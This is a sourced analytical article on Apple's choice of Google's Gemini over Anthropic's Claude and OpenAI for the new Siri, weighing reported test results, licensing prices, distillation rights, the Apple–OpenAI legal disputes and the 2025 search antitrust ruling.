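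Claude could have been clearly ahead in June, with Gemini catching up by the time Apple decided. Google and Apple were fine-tuning the custom model in September, and fine-tuning can greatly improve a model on the tasks a customer cares about. This would reconcile the interview with the earlier stories, but it can't explain why Gurman's newsletter had Anthropic ahead only a day before the interview. The newsletter also says Apple "ultimately" found Anthropic's model better, which sounds like a final result.

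A small lead would explain the difference more simply. Suppose that Claude completed 87% of 1,000 test requests and Gemini completed 85% of another 1,000. One person could truthfully say that Claude did better, and another could call the two roughly equal. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2 percentage points in about one in five such comparisons. These numbers are invented, but any test with a limited number of requests has the same problem.

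The accounts may also refer to different qualities. "Most promising for Siri's needs" could include speed, privacy or how easily a model works with apps, while "better model" might mean only the quality of its answers. Claude could have been better than Gemini at planning but only as good at summarising, which a single overall ranking would not show.

The newsletter deserves more weight than the interview summary because Gurman wrote it himself. The summary uses the phrase "roughly equivalent" without presenting it as a quotation. Cassinelli says in *Mark Gurman on TBPN* that a recording of the interview is on YouTube, which could settle the exact wording. The summary's details also call for some caution, because it attributes to OpenAI a price that would double annually for three years, whereas Gurman attributed similar terms to Anthropic in a later clip quoted by MacRumors (2026). Both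 companies may have asked for such terms, or the summary may have confused the two.

On balance, the reports suggest that Claude did better, most clearly in the early tests, but they don't support a large lead at the end. According to all of them, money counted heavily in the final choice, which makes more sense if Gemini was close behind. Gruber similarly argued that Apple had chosen between two very good models, both far ahead of the existing Siri. He compared the decision to buying a BMW at a much better price than a Mercedes one likes slightly more. But he was judging from the companies' public apps, not from anything Apple had tested.

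### What Apple has not disclosed

The only published description of the tasks is that Rockwell's team tried "basic requests". That could mean setting a timer or answering a factual question, which would reveal little about a planner. It isn't known how many requests the team tried or whether any had several steps, like the one about the airport.

No scores for quality, speed or cost have appeared either. Rockwell and other executives drew the conclusions in June, but nobody has reported who or what graded the answers. Apple could have used people, automatic checks of whether an app action succeeded, or another model as a judge. Each method has weaknesses. For example, people may prefer an answer that reads well over one that is correct, and an automatic check can confirm that Siri sent a message but not that the wording was sensible.

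The rankings are also hard to interpret because it is not known which versions of the models Apple tested. Apple asked Anthropic and OpenAI for custom models in June, but Google's is the only one that Bloomberg reported as delivered for the Siri project. If Apple compared Google's custom model with a standard version of Claude, Gemini had extra training for the job, so a lead for Claude would be more impressive than it looks. Gurman said in January 2026 that Apple was running custom versions of Claude on its own servers for internal tools, so Anthropic could evidently supply custom models. He did not connect those versions with the Siri tests.

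Public rankings of AI models can't fill the gap in what is known about Apple's tests. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Federighi on the finished system at the new Siri's launch in June 2026: "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers." His remark is one of the few on-record statements about what Google supplied. A public score for Gemini from autumn 2025 therefore measures a different model from the one Apple was adapting for Siri.

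## Why did Apple not choose Anthropic or OpenAI?

Apple reportedly passed over Anthropic because of its price. Accounts differ on whether Apple or OpenAI ended their talks, and why. These accounts all come from unnamed sources, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have given its own version on the record.

### What Anthropic reportedly asked for

Bloomberg first reported Anthropic's price on 30 June 2025, in its story about Apple's request for custom models. According to the passage quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp*, Anthropic wanted a multibillion-dollar annual fee that would rise sharply each year. Bloomberg described the terms as preliminary.

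In November, CNET's *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* put Anthropic's price lower, at $1.5 billion a year, which is 50% more than Google's. CNET credited "another Bloomberg report" without giving its title or date, so this figure is the hardest to trace. Apple and Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

Gurman gave a higher price in late January 2026. He told the talk show TBPN that Anthropic had wanted "several billion dollars a year", with the price doubling annually "for the next three years or so from what I understand". MacRumors' *New Siri* quoted a clip without the last words, which made the terms sound firmer. A few days earlier, his newsletter had also put the price at "several billion dollars annually", according to eWeek's *Apple's Google-Powered Siri Overhaul Set for February Debut*.

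These figures are hard to reconcile. $1.5 billion is less than "several billion", and CNET's wording suggests a flat price, while the June story and the January interview both describe one that rose every year. The figures would agree if $1.5 billion was only the first year's fee. Doubling it twice gives $3 billion and then $6 billion, so the average over three years would be $3.5 billion a year, which a reporter could fairly call several billion. Anthropic may also have lowered its price between June and November, in which case Gurman was later describing its opening demand. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. In every version Anthropic asked for more than Google, but all of them trace back to Bloomberg and its reporter, so they do not confirm one another.

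### What a doubling fee would cost

If a fee starts at P and doubles every year, Apple would pay P + 2P + 4P, or 7P, over three years. Gurman's words could also mean that the fee would double three times after the first year, which would add a fourth payment of 8P and bring the total to 15P.

The table compares such a fee with two flat prices. The $2 billion starting fee is only an illustration, chosen as the smallest round number that fits "multibillion-dollar".

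| Annual price | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Three-year total | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, doubling | $2bn | $4bn | $8bn | $16bn | $14bn | $30bn |
| $1.5 billion, flat | $1.5bn | $1.5bn | $1.5bn | $1.5bn | $4.5bn | $6bn |
| $1 billion, flat | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn | $3bn | $4bn |

If CNET's figure is right and the price was flat, Apple saved $1.5 billion over three years by not choosing Claude, a fairly modest amount that a company might well pay for a better model. Gurman later reported a doubling fee, which would have made Claude $11 billion more expensive than Gemini over the same period. Claude would have had to be much better than Gemini to justify that cost.

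Apple would also have paid the most when Claude was hardest to replace. Each year, its engineers would have fitted more of Siri's instructions, app actions and tests to Claude while the price went up. In the illustration, Apple would be paying $8 billion a year when talks on renewing the contract began. Gurman said Anthropic had Apple "over a barrel". He also expects models to become commodities, which buyers treat as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. In that case, Apple would have been committed to a rising fee while similar models got cheaper.

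The reports don't explain why Anthropic asked for so much. The cost of answering Siri's requests probably wasn't the reason, because Claude would have run on Apple's servers. But Anthropic would have had to train and update a custom model and let another company run it, probably without gaining many customers of its own. It may also have judged in June that Apple had few alternatives.

Apple could have afforded even the higher price. It estimated that its revenue for the last quarter of 2025 would be almost $140 billion, according to a passage from Gurman's newsletter that Parekh quotes in *AI*. The $14 billion in the illustration is about a tenth of that. Gurman called Apple "extremely frugal" when he discussed its acquisitions, and it may have been frugal about licensing a model too.

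### How close did Apple come to choosing Claude?

In the January interview, Gurman said Apple "was going to rebuild Siri around Claude" and had not planned to use Google until a few months earlier. Bloomberg reported nothing that definite at the time. Its June story said Apple was at an early stage of investigating outside models and had not made a final decision. After reports that summer that executives might sideline Apple's own models, its leaders reportedly called an emergency staff meeting and bluntly dismissed the idea, according to iClarified's *Apple Overhauls AI Strategy With Google Partnership and Two New Siri Upgrades* (2026). They may have been trying to reassure a team that was losing people. Perhaps the plan to use Claude became firmer later in the summer, or perhaps Gurman simplified the story in retelling it.

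Apple seems to have given up on Claude once it had a cheaper alternative, not when it first learned Anthropic's price. The two companies already disagreed about price in June, yet Claude was still the main outside candidate in mid-August. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Gurman's November interview, Anthropic led until about two months before the Google deal closed. This suggests that Anthropic lost its lead around September, when Apple had begun testing Google's custom model.

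Gurman's newsletter, as quoted by Parekh, called the partnership with Google "the only viable one". Claude had also done well in Apple's tests, but Apple would not pay what Anthropic wanted, so "viable" must refer to more than the quality of the model.

### Claude as a tool for Apple's staff

Although Apple chose Gemini, Gurman told TBPN that the company "runs on Anthropic at this point" and uses Claude for much of its product development and many internal tools. Apple has not confirmed this, and Gurman did not say how much Apple pays Anthropic.

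Apple's decision to pay for Claude at work is consistent with refusing it for Siri, because the costs and benefits are so different. If Apple gave Claude to 100,000 employees at $1,000 each per year, it would spend $100 million. If an hour of an engineer's time costs Apple $100, Claude would pay for itself by saving that engineer ten hours a year. Apple could also limit Claude to the teams that benefit most, or stop paying for teams that rarely use it.

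Siri's potential audience is far larger. Apple had more than two billion active devices in January 2026, according to RTÉ's *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri*, though not all of them can run the new Siri, which MacRumors expected to need at least an iPhone 15 Pro. If 500 million devices could use it, a $2 billion fee would be $4 per device, or $16 if the fee doubled twice. Siri has no subscription fee, so Apple would have to recover the money indirectly, such as by selling more phones. Somewhat better answers may please users without bringing in extra revenue.

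A model used inside the company is also easier to replace than one used in Siri. Programmers can switch to another coding assistant and check its output as they work. Siri's users can't inspect each step before relying on the answer, so Apple would have to test a new model across every feature that depends on it.

The disagreement over Siri doesn't seem to have damaged Apple's relations with Anthropic. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026) reported that Apple was testing Claude as one of several chatbots that users could choose as add-ons.

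### Did OpenAI turn Apple down?

One explanation for OpenAI's exit is also about money, but it may actually describe Anthropic. According to TBPN Digest's November summary, OpenAI demanded an investment stake and a fee of at least $1 billion in the first year, doubling annually for three years. Apple rejected these terms, and OpenAI was out of the contest early.

Other accounts attribute the steep fee to Anthropic. Bloomberg did so in June 2025, as did Gurman in his own words in January 2026, when he again mentioned doubling and three years. TBPN Digest's *Apple weighs outsourcing Siri to Anthropic or OpenAI in major strategic reversal* (2025) also attributed the fee to Anthropic. It described OpenAI as more flexible and said the company was offering other arrangements, possibly including one that would make money from advertising. The November summary therefore probably confused the two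 companies, at least about the fee. The other accounts don't mention the investment stake, so OpenAI could really have demanded it. The summary doesn't explain the stake, but it presumably means that Apple would have bought shares in its supplier. Unless the recording of the November interview confirms the summary, it is weak evidence that Apple rejected OpenAI over price.

If the fee was Anthropic's, it suggests a lower starting price than the one in the illustration. A fee that starts at $1 billion and doubles each year costs $7 billion over three years.

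The Financial Times published a different account within days of the January 2026 announcement. A person close to OpenAI told the newspaper that in autumn 2025 the company made "a conscious decision" not to become Apple's "custom model provider". It would instead focus on building its own AI device, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal*. OpenAI declined to comment.

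It is unclear whether Apple ever made OpenAI an offer. 9to5Mac pointed out that the wording would also fit a decision to refuse if Apple ever made one. iDrop News' *Why Apple Chose Google’s Brain Over OpenAI’s Ambition* noted that OpenAI had at least seemed willing to listen in June. The closest known thing to an offer is Apple's request that month for a custom model to test, which fits the phrase "custom model provider", but requesting a trial version is very different from offering a contract.

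The timing also makes it less likely that OpenAI dramatically refused Apple. OpenAI had probably dropped out of the tests by the end of the summer, so a decision made in autumn may not have affected the outcome. OpenAI may well have decided not to pursue the role, but Apple could have lost interest first.

In May 2026, Bloomberg gave another reason for OpenAI's reluctance to work on the new models. People familiar with the matter said the company "felt burned" by the ChatGPT add-on. An unnamed OpenAI executive complained that Apple's market power let it dictate terms.

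OpenAI had reason to be disappointed with the add-on. It had hoped for billions of dollars a year in subscriptions but earned far less, the same story reported. Users often had to say "ChatGPT" to get an answer from it, and the answers appeared in a small window with limited information. OpenAI's studies found that Apple's customers overwhelmingly preferred the separate ChatGPT app. A source told The Information that the arrangement had brought OpenAI almost no extra traffic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026).

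These complaints are less relevant to a deal to supply an underlying model. If Apple paid a fixed fee, OpenAI would earn the same amount however prominently Apple displayed its name. They would matter more if the payment depended on advertising or subscriptions, as in the flexible arrangements that OpenAI was reportedly offering in mid-2025. OpenAI would then again have relied on Apple to promote a product that Apple controlled.

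Gruber was also sceptical because of the claim's timing. In Daring Fireball's *Gurman Reports that OpenAI Is Unhappy With Apple Deal* (2026), he wrote that it would have been easier to believe before Apple announced its agreement with Google. The same objection applies to the Financial Times account, which also appeared after the announcement. A company that has lost a contract has an interest in saying it never wanted the contract. By May, OpenAI was preparing possible legal action against Apple, so the people speaking for it had another reason to portray Apple as a bad partner.

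### OpenAI's devices as a motive

OpenAI's hardware plans could have made either Apple or OpenAI reluctant to make a deal. In May 2025, OpenAI bought io, a startup from Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for $6.4 billion, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). Former Apple executives run the business, and Bloomberg described its work as an attempt to create an alternative to the iPhone and other devices.

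Gurman presents this as Apple's reason for not choosing OpenAI. He told TBPN that Apple would never have worked with a company "trying to put you out of business", however good its technology. According to iClarified's summary, his January newsletter also mentioned OpenAI's recruitment of Apple's staff. Bloomberg reported that by May 2026 Apple's executives had been angry about the recruitment for more than a year, and that OpenAI was offering engineers stock worth millions of dollars more than Apple did.

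But Apple already knew about OpenAI's device project when it asked OpenAI for a custom model. OpenAI's purchase of io was public in May 2025, and Bloomberg reported Apple's request at the end of June. OpenAI's recruitment of Apple employees had probably begun to annoy Apple by then too. The rivalry therefore did not rule OpenAI out from the start, unless Apple was using the talks mainly to press Anthropic for a lower price. That would have been a sensible tactic even if Apple didn't want OpenAI's model.

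Apple still used OpenAI's technology elsewhere. In the same interview, Gurman said it powered some AI features, including image generation, in a set of creative apps Apple had launched that day. He thought OpenAI was still a little better than Google at images. Depending on a rival is less risky there because Apple can replace an image generator without rebuilding Siri. Gurman's statement that Apple would never work with OpenAI makes sense only if it refers to the underlying model.

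Rivalry in hardware can't be the whole explanation, because Google sells Pixel phones and makes Android, the iPhone's main competitor. The Decoder suggested that Apple may have seen the Ive project as a threat and the Pixel as a minor concern. Apple and Google had also worked together for years under the search agreement, while OpenAI was hiring the people who designed and built Apple's products.

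It is also uncertain how much the devices worried Apple. In November 2025, according to TBPN Digest, Gurman said Apple was confident it could copy any competitor's successful product. In January he doubted that OpenAI's planned earbuds would sell well and said Apple could respond by adding Gemini to AirPods. He did expect OpenAI to make a phone eventually.

OpenAI's motive is easier to understand. Improving Siri would have made the iPhone more attractive just as OpenAI was trying to persuade people to buy something else. Building a custom model for Apple would also have taken its engineers' time away from its own products. A large enough fee might have made up for this, but there is no reliable account of what OpenAI asked for.

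Bloomberg reported that Apple also had some concerns about ChatGPT's privacy standards, but had accepted the ChatGPT add-on in 2024 because Apple's own models were far from ready. Privacy is a weaker reason to reject OpenAI as the underlying supplier, because a custom model would have run on servers that Apple controlled, whereas the add-on sends requests to OpenAI.

### The legal disputes of 2026

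Relations between Apple and OpenAI became much worse after Apple chose Google. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was working with an outside law firm and might send Apple a notice alleging breach of contract over the ChatGPT add-on. A New York Times story carried by The Star, *OpenAI considers legal action against Apple in strained relationship* (2026), cited its own source for the same plan. Gruber noted that Bloomberg's story did not identify any contract term Apple had broken. OpenAI's disappointment with how Apple presented ChatGPT would not establish a breach by itself, since Apple may never have promised more.

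Apple went to court first, filing a federal lawsuit in California on 10 July accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets to build hardware, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple alleges that OpenAI executives and former Apple employees worked together to obtain information about unreleased products. *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple also accuses employees of taking prototypes to "show and tell" job interviews. When Apple sued, more than 400 former Apple staff were working at OpenAI.

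OpenAI said it knew of no evidence for the allegations and defended people's right to change jobs. In August it asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the real issue was Apple's difficulty retaining engineers and keeping up in AI, Axios reported. At the end of the month it blamed Apple's "own sloppy procedures" for any loss of secrets, while Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence.

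The lawsuit supports Gurman's view that Apple regarded OpenAI as a serious hardware rival, but Apple filed it a year after the tests, and the allegations are unproven. It concerns devices, not the choice of a model for Siri. Apple treats the ChatGPT agreement as separate and is not challenging it, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). The companies could keep that agreement while fighting in court, which is another reason to doubt that rivalry alone prevented a second one.

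In October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI has since claimed a former employee gave Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product. OpenAI asked the court for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims.

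## What did Google offer that the others did not?

The clearest difference in the reports is that Google asked for less money. It also let Apple adapt Gemini and train smaller models from it, though nobody has reported whether Anthropic or OpenAI refused the same rights. Apple and Google disclosed no terms when they confirmed the agreement, Bloomberg Government noted, so the contract details come from unnamed people. Much more is publicly known about their older search agreement because Google had to defend it in court.

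### About $1 billion a year

Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* (5 November 2025) reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The companies were still finalising the agreement.

Google's price had apparently helped it two months earlier. According to TBPN Digest's *Apple strikes deal with Google to test Gemini-powered Siri* (2025), a talk show summary from 3 September, Google won the testing agreement by accepting better financial terms than Anthropic, which wanted over $1.5 billion a year.

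In January 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing a person familiar with the agreement, that it was a cloud computing contract that "could lead to" payments of several billion dollars over the years. Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features* quotes the passage.

Bloomberg's figure of $1 billion a year is consistent with the Financial Times's "several billion dollars", and 9to5Mac thought so too. The joint statement from Google and Apple describes a "multi-year collaboration" without giving its length. At $1 billion a year, Apple would pay $3 billion over three years or $5 billion over five. iClarified's *Apple Avoids AI Infrastructure Arms Race With Multi-Billion Dollar Google Deal* (2026) cites an estimate by Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management that the deal could be worth $5 billion to Google. Because the length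 of the deal is unknown, "several billion dollars" would also fit an annual fee of $700 million or $2 billion. But the Financial Times had its own source, so its report is better support for Bloomberg's figure than another website repeating it.

The figures may also measure different things. Bloomberg described a payment for access to a model. Cloud customers usually pay for the computing they use, often with a minimum commitment, so the total depends on demand. The words "could lead to" suggest that Apple's bill may vary in this way. In November Bloomberg expected the model to run on Apple's own servers, so it is unclear what computing Apple would buy from Google. Apple might have needed Google's machines to adapt the model, or to handle some of Siri's requests later. If Apple pays for that separately, the arrangement costs more than $1 billion a year.

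Either way, the price is low compared with the cost of building such models. Apple spent $12.7 billion on property, plant and equipment in its 2025 financial year, while Google was expected to spend about $90 billion, iClarified reported. Those sums cover much more than AI models, but they show how far Apple was from matching Google's investment in data centres.

### The right to make smaller models

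After the companies announced the deal, The Information reported that it gave Apple more freedom than previously known. The 
site had already reported that Apple could fine-tune Gemini to answer the way Apple wanted. According to one person with direct knowledge, Apple also has "complete access" to the model in its own data centres and can use it to produce smaller models that handle specific tasks or run directly on Apple's devices.

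Apple needs small models because Gemini is too large to run on a phone. With 1.2 trillion parameters, Gemini would take up about 2,400 gigabytes before compression, 400 times as much as Apple's model for devices. Distillation can transfer some of Gemini's ability to a model that fits. A model on the phone can work without an internet connection, and Apple pays nothing for server time when someone uses it.

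Having the large model in its own data centres could also make Apple's distillation more effective. Suppose a user tells Siri, "Let Sam know I'm running late." Gemini's answer alone would show only that it chose to send a message. Full access to the model could also show the probability it gave each option, which might be (to invent some numbers) 90% for a message, 8% for a phone call and 2% for a reminder. The small model can then learn that a call would have been a reasonable second choice and a reminder a poor one. The Information did not specify whether Apple's access includes these probabilities, but "complete access" suggests that it does.

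Permission matters as well as access, because AI companies commonly forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models. They do this because a customer with a good copy may stop paying for the original. Apple hoped to replace Gemini with its own technology eventually, according to the Bloomberg passages in 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*. It hoped to have its own trillion-parameter model ready for customers as early as 2026.

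Distillation would make that change easier. Each task that Apple moves to one of its own small models no longer needs Gemini day to day, which strengthens Apple's position when it renegotiates. The agreement is also not exclusive, according to an unnamed source cited by TechBriefly (2026), so Apple could bring in another supplier.

How much independence Apple gains depends on terms that nobody has reported, such as whether it may keep using the distilled models after the contract ends, and whether it may use Gemini's answers to train a large replacement for Gemini as well as smaller models. Even if Apple may keep the distilled models, they would gradually go out of date, and it would need another large model to improve them.

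It is also unclear how unusual Google's offer was. Apple reportedly runs Claude on its own servers for internal tools, so Google was not the only company willing to let Apple host its model. Distillation is a more sensitive request because it can gradually reduce a customer's need for the original model. Google may have agreed to it more readily because it makes most of its money from advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to their models. But there is no report that either company refused.

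Google also owns its cloud, which may have been another advantage. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Fortune (2026) that this might have let Google offer privacy and intellectual property guarantees that its rivals couldn't match. He was theorising and was not part of the talks. His point applies mainly to whatever Apple runs on Google's servers, since Apple can protect data on its own servers whoever made the model.

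### The search agreement

Google already had a very valuable search contract with Apple. Apple makes Google the default search engine in Safari, and Google gives Apple a share of the advertising revenue from those searches. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion worldwide in 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In August 2024 the companies also agreed to bring Google Lens, which searches with a picture, to Apple's devices, with Apple again receiving a share of the advertising revenue.

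In his newsletter of 2 November, as quoted by Gruber, Gurman wrote that Google "made more sense financially", partly because of its existing search relationship with Apple. He did not explain how the relationship helped.

The search partnership could have helped Google in several ways. The companies' executives and lawyers already knew each other, and their engineers had worked together during the earlier Gemini talks. Google may have offered a lower price to protect a partnership that brings it a large share of its searches. Apple may have wanted to avoid giving Google a reason to bargain harder over search. These explanations are speculative, and no report describes a clause connecting the two contracts.

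Gruber wrote that if Apple pays Google $1 billion and receives more than $20 billion from it in search income, Apple is in effect getting its own private copy of Gemini for a 5% reduction in that income. He called this "an amazing deal for Apple".

The arithmetic is right, and Apple could easily afford Gemini, but that doesn't mean Gemini was cheap, because the two payments are for different things. Google pays Apple for searches that earn it advertising revenue, and would presumably have kept paying if Apple had chosen Claude. Apple would then still have received its $20 billion, and a model costing $1.5 billion would have taken 7.5% of it instead of 5%, which is also a small share.

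A better way to judge whether Google's price was low is to compare it with what the other companies wanted and what Apple would have spent to build an equally good model. The $20 billion would affect the choice only if choosing Gemini changed how much of it Apple received or how secure that money was. Gurman's remark hints at such a connection, but Gruber's comparison can't establish one.

### The September 2025 ruling

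For much of 2025, Apple didn't know whether Google's search payments would continue. The Justice Department and a group of states had asked Judge Mehta to ban nearly all such payments to phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers. He refused on 2 September. Apple's shares rose in late trading, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Gains on US Ruling That Spares Search Deal With Google* (2025).

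Mehta accepted that there was a sound case for banning the payments. They discouraged companies from trying other search engines, and Cue had conceded that they discouraged Apple from building its own. But a ban might have hurt those companies and their customers. Many of the companies would probably have kept Google as the default anyway because it was the best search engine, so Google would have kept their searches and saved billions of dollars. Mehta was also reassured by the huge investments in AI companies, which he thought were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

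Google was therefore allowed to keep paying for the placement of its search engine, its Chrome browser and its AI products. It also kept Chrome and the Android operating system. But the ruling barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. In particular, Google could not:

- require a company to carry one of these products in order to license another Google app, such as the Play Store;
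- make payments for placing one app depend on the placement of another;
- make a share of revenue depend on keeping a product in place for more than a year;
- prevent a partner from also offering a competing search engine, browser or AI product.

Google also had to share some search data with qualified competitors.

Gemini came up in the ruling because Mehta wanted to stop Google from using its power in search to dominate AI as well. He specified that Google could not sign an exclusive agreement to distribute any of its AI products in Safari or on Apple's devices. He wrote that, based on evidence from that spring's trial, Google's models had no "distinct advantage" over competitors' models in factual accuracy or other technical benchmarks. This finding is weak evidence about the custom model that Apple was about to test, but it makes it less likely that Google was far ahead when the search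 began.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia set out the detailed rules on 5 December in its *Final Judgment* (2025), which names Siri. Google may pay Apple to make Google Search or a Google AI product the default in Siri or Safari, but it may not make payment for one default conditional on another. Any such agreement must expire after a year and let Apple promote competitors. Google had proposed longer contracts that partners could leave each year, but the court preferred a fixed end date because it would give competitors a regular chance to bid.

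The one-year limit may not apply to the multi-year Gemini agreement that the companies announced five weeks later. The order mainly covers what Google gives its partners for distributing its products, whereas Apple is reportedly paying Google for technology to use under Apple's own name. The order also defines a Google AI product as one that Google offers and that answers questions on a wide range of topics. The Gemini app clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear that using a custom Gemini model makes Siri qualify. No known ruling has settled the question.

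The order makes it harder for Google to connect the search and Gemini contracts. Its definition of payment includes "preferential licensing terms". If Google offered Apple a discount on Gemini in return for remaining the default in Safari, the discount would probably count as payment for that default, and the one-year limit would apply. The order took effect on 3 February 2026, after the companies announced their agreement, but they already knew what was in it.

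### Did the ruling or Gemini 3 decide the timing?

In late January 2026, Gurman said Apple was "not going to use Google" for the new Siri until "a few months ago", according to MacRumors. Two suggested explanations for the change are the September ruling and the release of Gemini 3, a new generation of Google's model.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | News that Google is training a custom model for Apple | Unnamed sources |
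| 2 September 2025 | Ruling allows the search payments to continue | Court document |
| 3 September 2025 | News of a formal agreement to test Google's model | Unnamed sources |
| 2 November 2025 | Gurman's newsletter describes the plan to use Gemini | Unnamed sources |
| 5 November 2025 | News of the $1 billion price, with the agreement nearly final | Unnamed sources |
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 | Company announcement |
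| 12 January 2026 | Apple and Google announce the agreement | Company announcement |

Apple agreed to test Google's model in early September, so Google was already in contention by then. Google released Gemini 3 later, sixteen days after Gurman's newsletter and thirteen days after Bloomberg reported that the companies were finalising their agreement. These dates contradict Cult of Mac's *Apple almost rebuilt Siri around Claude*, which credits Gemini 3 with putting Google "firmly back in contention".

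Gemini 3 could still have played a smaller part. Google may have shown Apple an early version or used some of the same improvements in the custom model, although neither has been reported. Gemini 3's release might also have reassured Apple during the eight weeks before the announcement, but Apple had reportedly chosen Google by then.

The ruling fits the dates better, since news of the testing agreement came a day later. 9to5Mac wrote that the pending decision had reportedly prevented a Gemini deal, but it did not identify the original report, and the passage is about the add-on Apple had been discussing since 2024. Cult of Mac also mentions the court case as a reason Google had not been a candidate earlier. Neither article quotes anyone at Apple or Google, so a link between the ruling and the choice of an underlying model remains an inference.

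There are two reasons to be cautious about linking the ruling to Apple's choice. Google was already training the custom model in August, so Apple had approached it before the ruling. The proposed payment ban also covered payments from Google to companies such as Apple, and would not by itself have stopped Apple from paying Google for a model.

The ruling could have mattered indirectly. Once the search payments were no longer in immediate danger, Apple could expect to remain Google's partner for years, which made a second contract with Google less risky. That might have encouraged Apple to sign the testing agreement when it did, but the companies could have been ready to sign that week anyway.

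Gurman's account makes sense without either event. "A few months" before late January could mean September or October, when Apple was testing the custom model. An adequate model at a lower price than Claude's would have been reason enough for Apple to change its plans.

### Why might Google accept a low price?

Google has not explained its price, so any account of its motives is speculation. The $1 billion fee may not have been low for Google, which had already paid to develop Gemini. If Apple ran the model on its own servers, Apple would pay for most of the computing. Google's extra costs would then be mainly the custom training and the engineers who supported Apple, so much of the fee could be profit.

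The money mattered little to Google, though. Gruber pointed out that the company had just reported more than $100 billion in revenue for a single quarter. At that rate, $1 billion a year is about a quarter of 1% of its sales. Gruber wondered why Google had agreed to what looked like "a steal", and suggested that it might want to keep competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic away from Apple.

This makes particular sense for OpenAI. Cue had testified that AI companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity were the ones with a chance of competing with Google to be Safari's default. Supplying Siri's model would give one of them experience with the kinds of questions people ask Google. The argument is weaker for Anthropic, because Google invests in it and would have gained a little from its success with Apple.

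Google may also have wanted to protect its search business. According to 9to5Mac's account of Bloomberg's September story, Apple was developing an AI search feature called World Knowledge Answers, which might run on Google's model. When Siri answers a question itself, the user may not search for it on Google, which then loses a chance to earn advertising revenue. If Siri was going to take some of those searches anyway, Google was better off being paid for the answers than leaving the work to a competitor.

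Google's search index was also useful for such a feature, and other AI companies found it hard to match. Google's cloud business sells grounding, which lets a model draw on Google's search results. According to the September ruling, Google turned down OpenAI's request for a similar partnership. OpenAI then built its own search index because it had quality problems with other suppliers. The joint statement mentions Google's "cloud technology" as well as its models, but it is not known whether the agreement includes grounding.

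Fortune suggested that the bigger benefit for Google was access to Apple's enormous customer base. But those customers don't see Google's name in Siri, and Apple doesn't let its partners train on customers' data. Any benefit from reaching them would have to come later, for example if the companies also agreed to offer Gemini as an add-on. TBPN Digest's September summary mentions the possibility that both companies hoped to eventually make money from purchases Siri makes for users.

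The publicity may have been worth more to Google than Apple's payments. In November, Bloomberg expected Apple to treat Google as a behind-the-scenes supplier and thought the companies were unlikely to promote the partnership. Two months later they announced it together, and Google published the statement on its blog. Fortune (2026) reported that day that a leading technology analyst had called it a major moment of validation for Google. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth around $4 trillion, so a 1% rise in its share price would add $40 billion to its value, as much as Apple would pay in forty years at the reported price. It isn't known whether Google asked for the announcement as part of the deal.

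## Does Apple's explanation match the reports?

The one reason Apple has given for choosing Google is that it found Google's technology to be "the most capable foundation" for its models, according to the companies' joint statement of 12 January 2026. Ten weeks earlier, Gurman had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had the better model but Google "made more sense financially". Both accounts could be true, depending on what Apple meant by a capable foundation.

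### The wording of the joint statement

The companies' four-sentence statement on Google's blog mentions a "careful evaluation", which fits the reports that Apple tested several models, but the companies did not say what Apple had compared with Google's technology. "Most capable" implies at least one alternative, which could have been Claude, ChatGPT or only Apple's own models. The statement says that "Apple determined" this, so Google did not itself claim to have beaten a rival.

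Because Apple was choosing a "foundation" for the Apple Foundation Models, it would care how easily it could adapt and shrink Google's model, as well as how well that model answered questions. The companies also applied the phrase to "Google's AI technology" rather than to Gemini, which could include training software, chips and cloud services. Apple's praise was therefore for a broader package than the models Gurman compared.

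The companies wrote that Apple's next models would be "based on" Gemini and Google's cloud technology. "Based on" could mean that Apple runs a lightly adapted Gemini under its own name, or that it trains smaller models on Gemini's answers. Apple's later technical descriptions fit the second arrangement better. "Cloud technology" could mean that Apple uses Google's machines to train its models, to answer Siri's requests, or for both.

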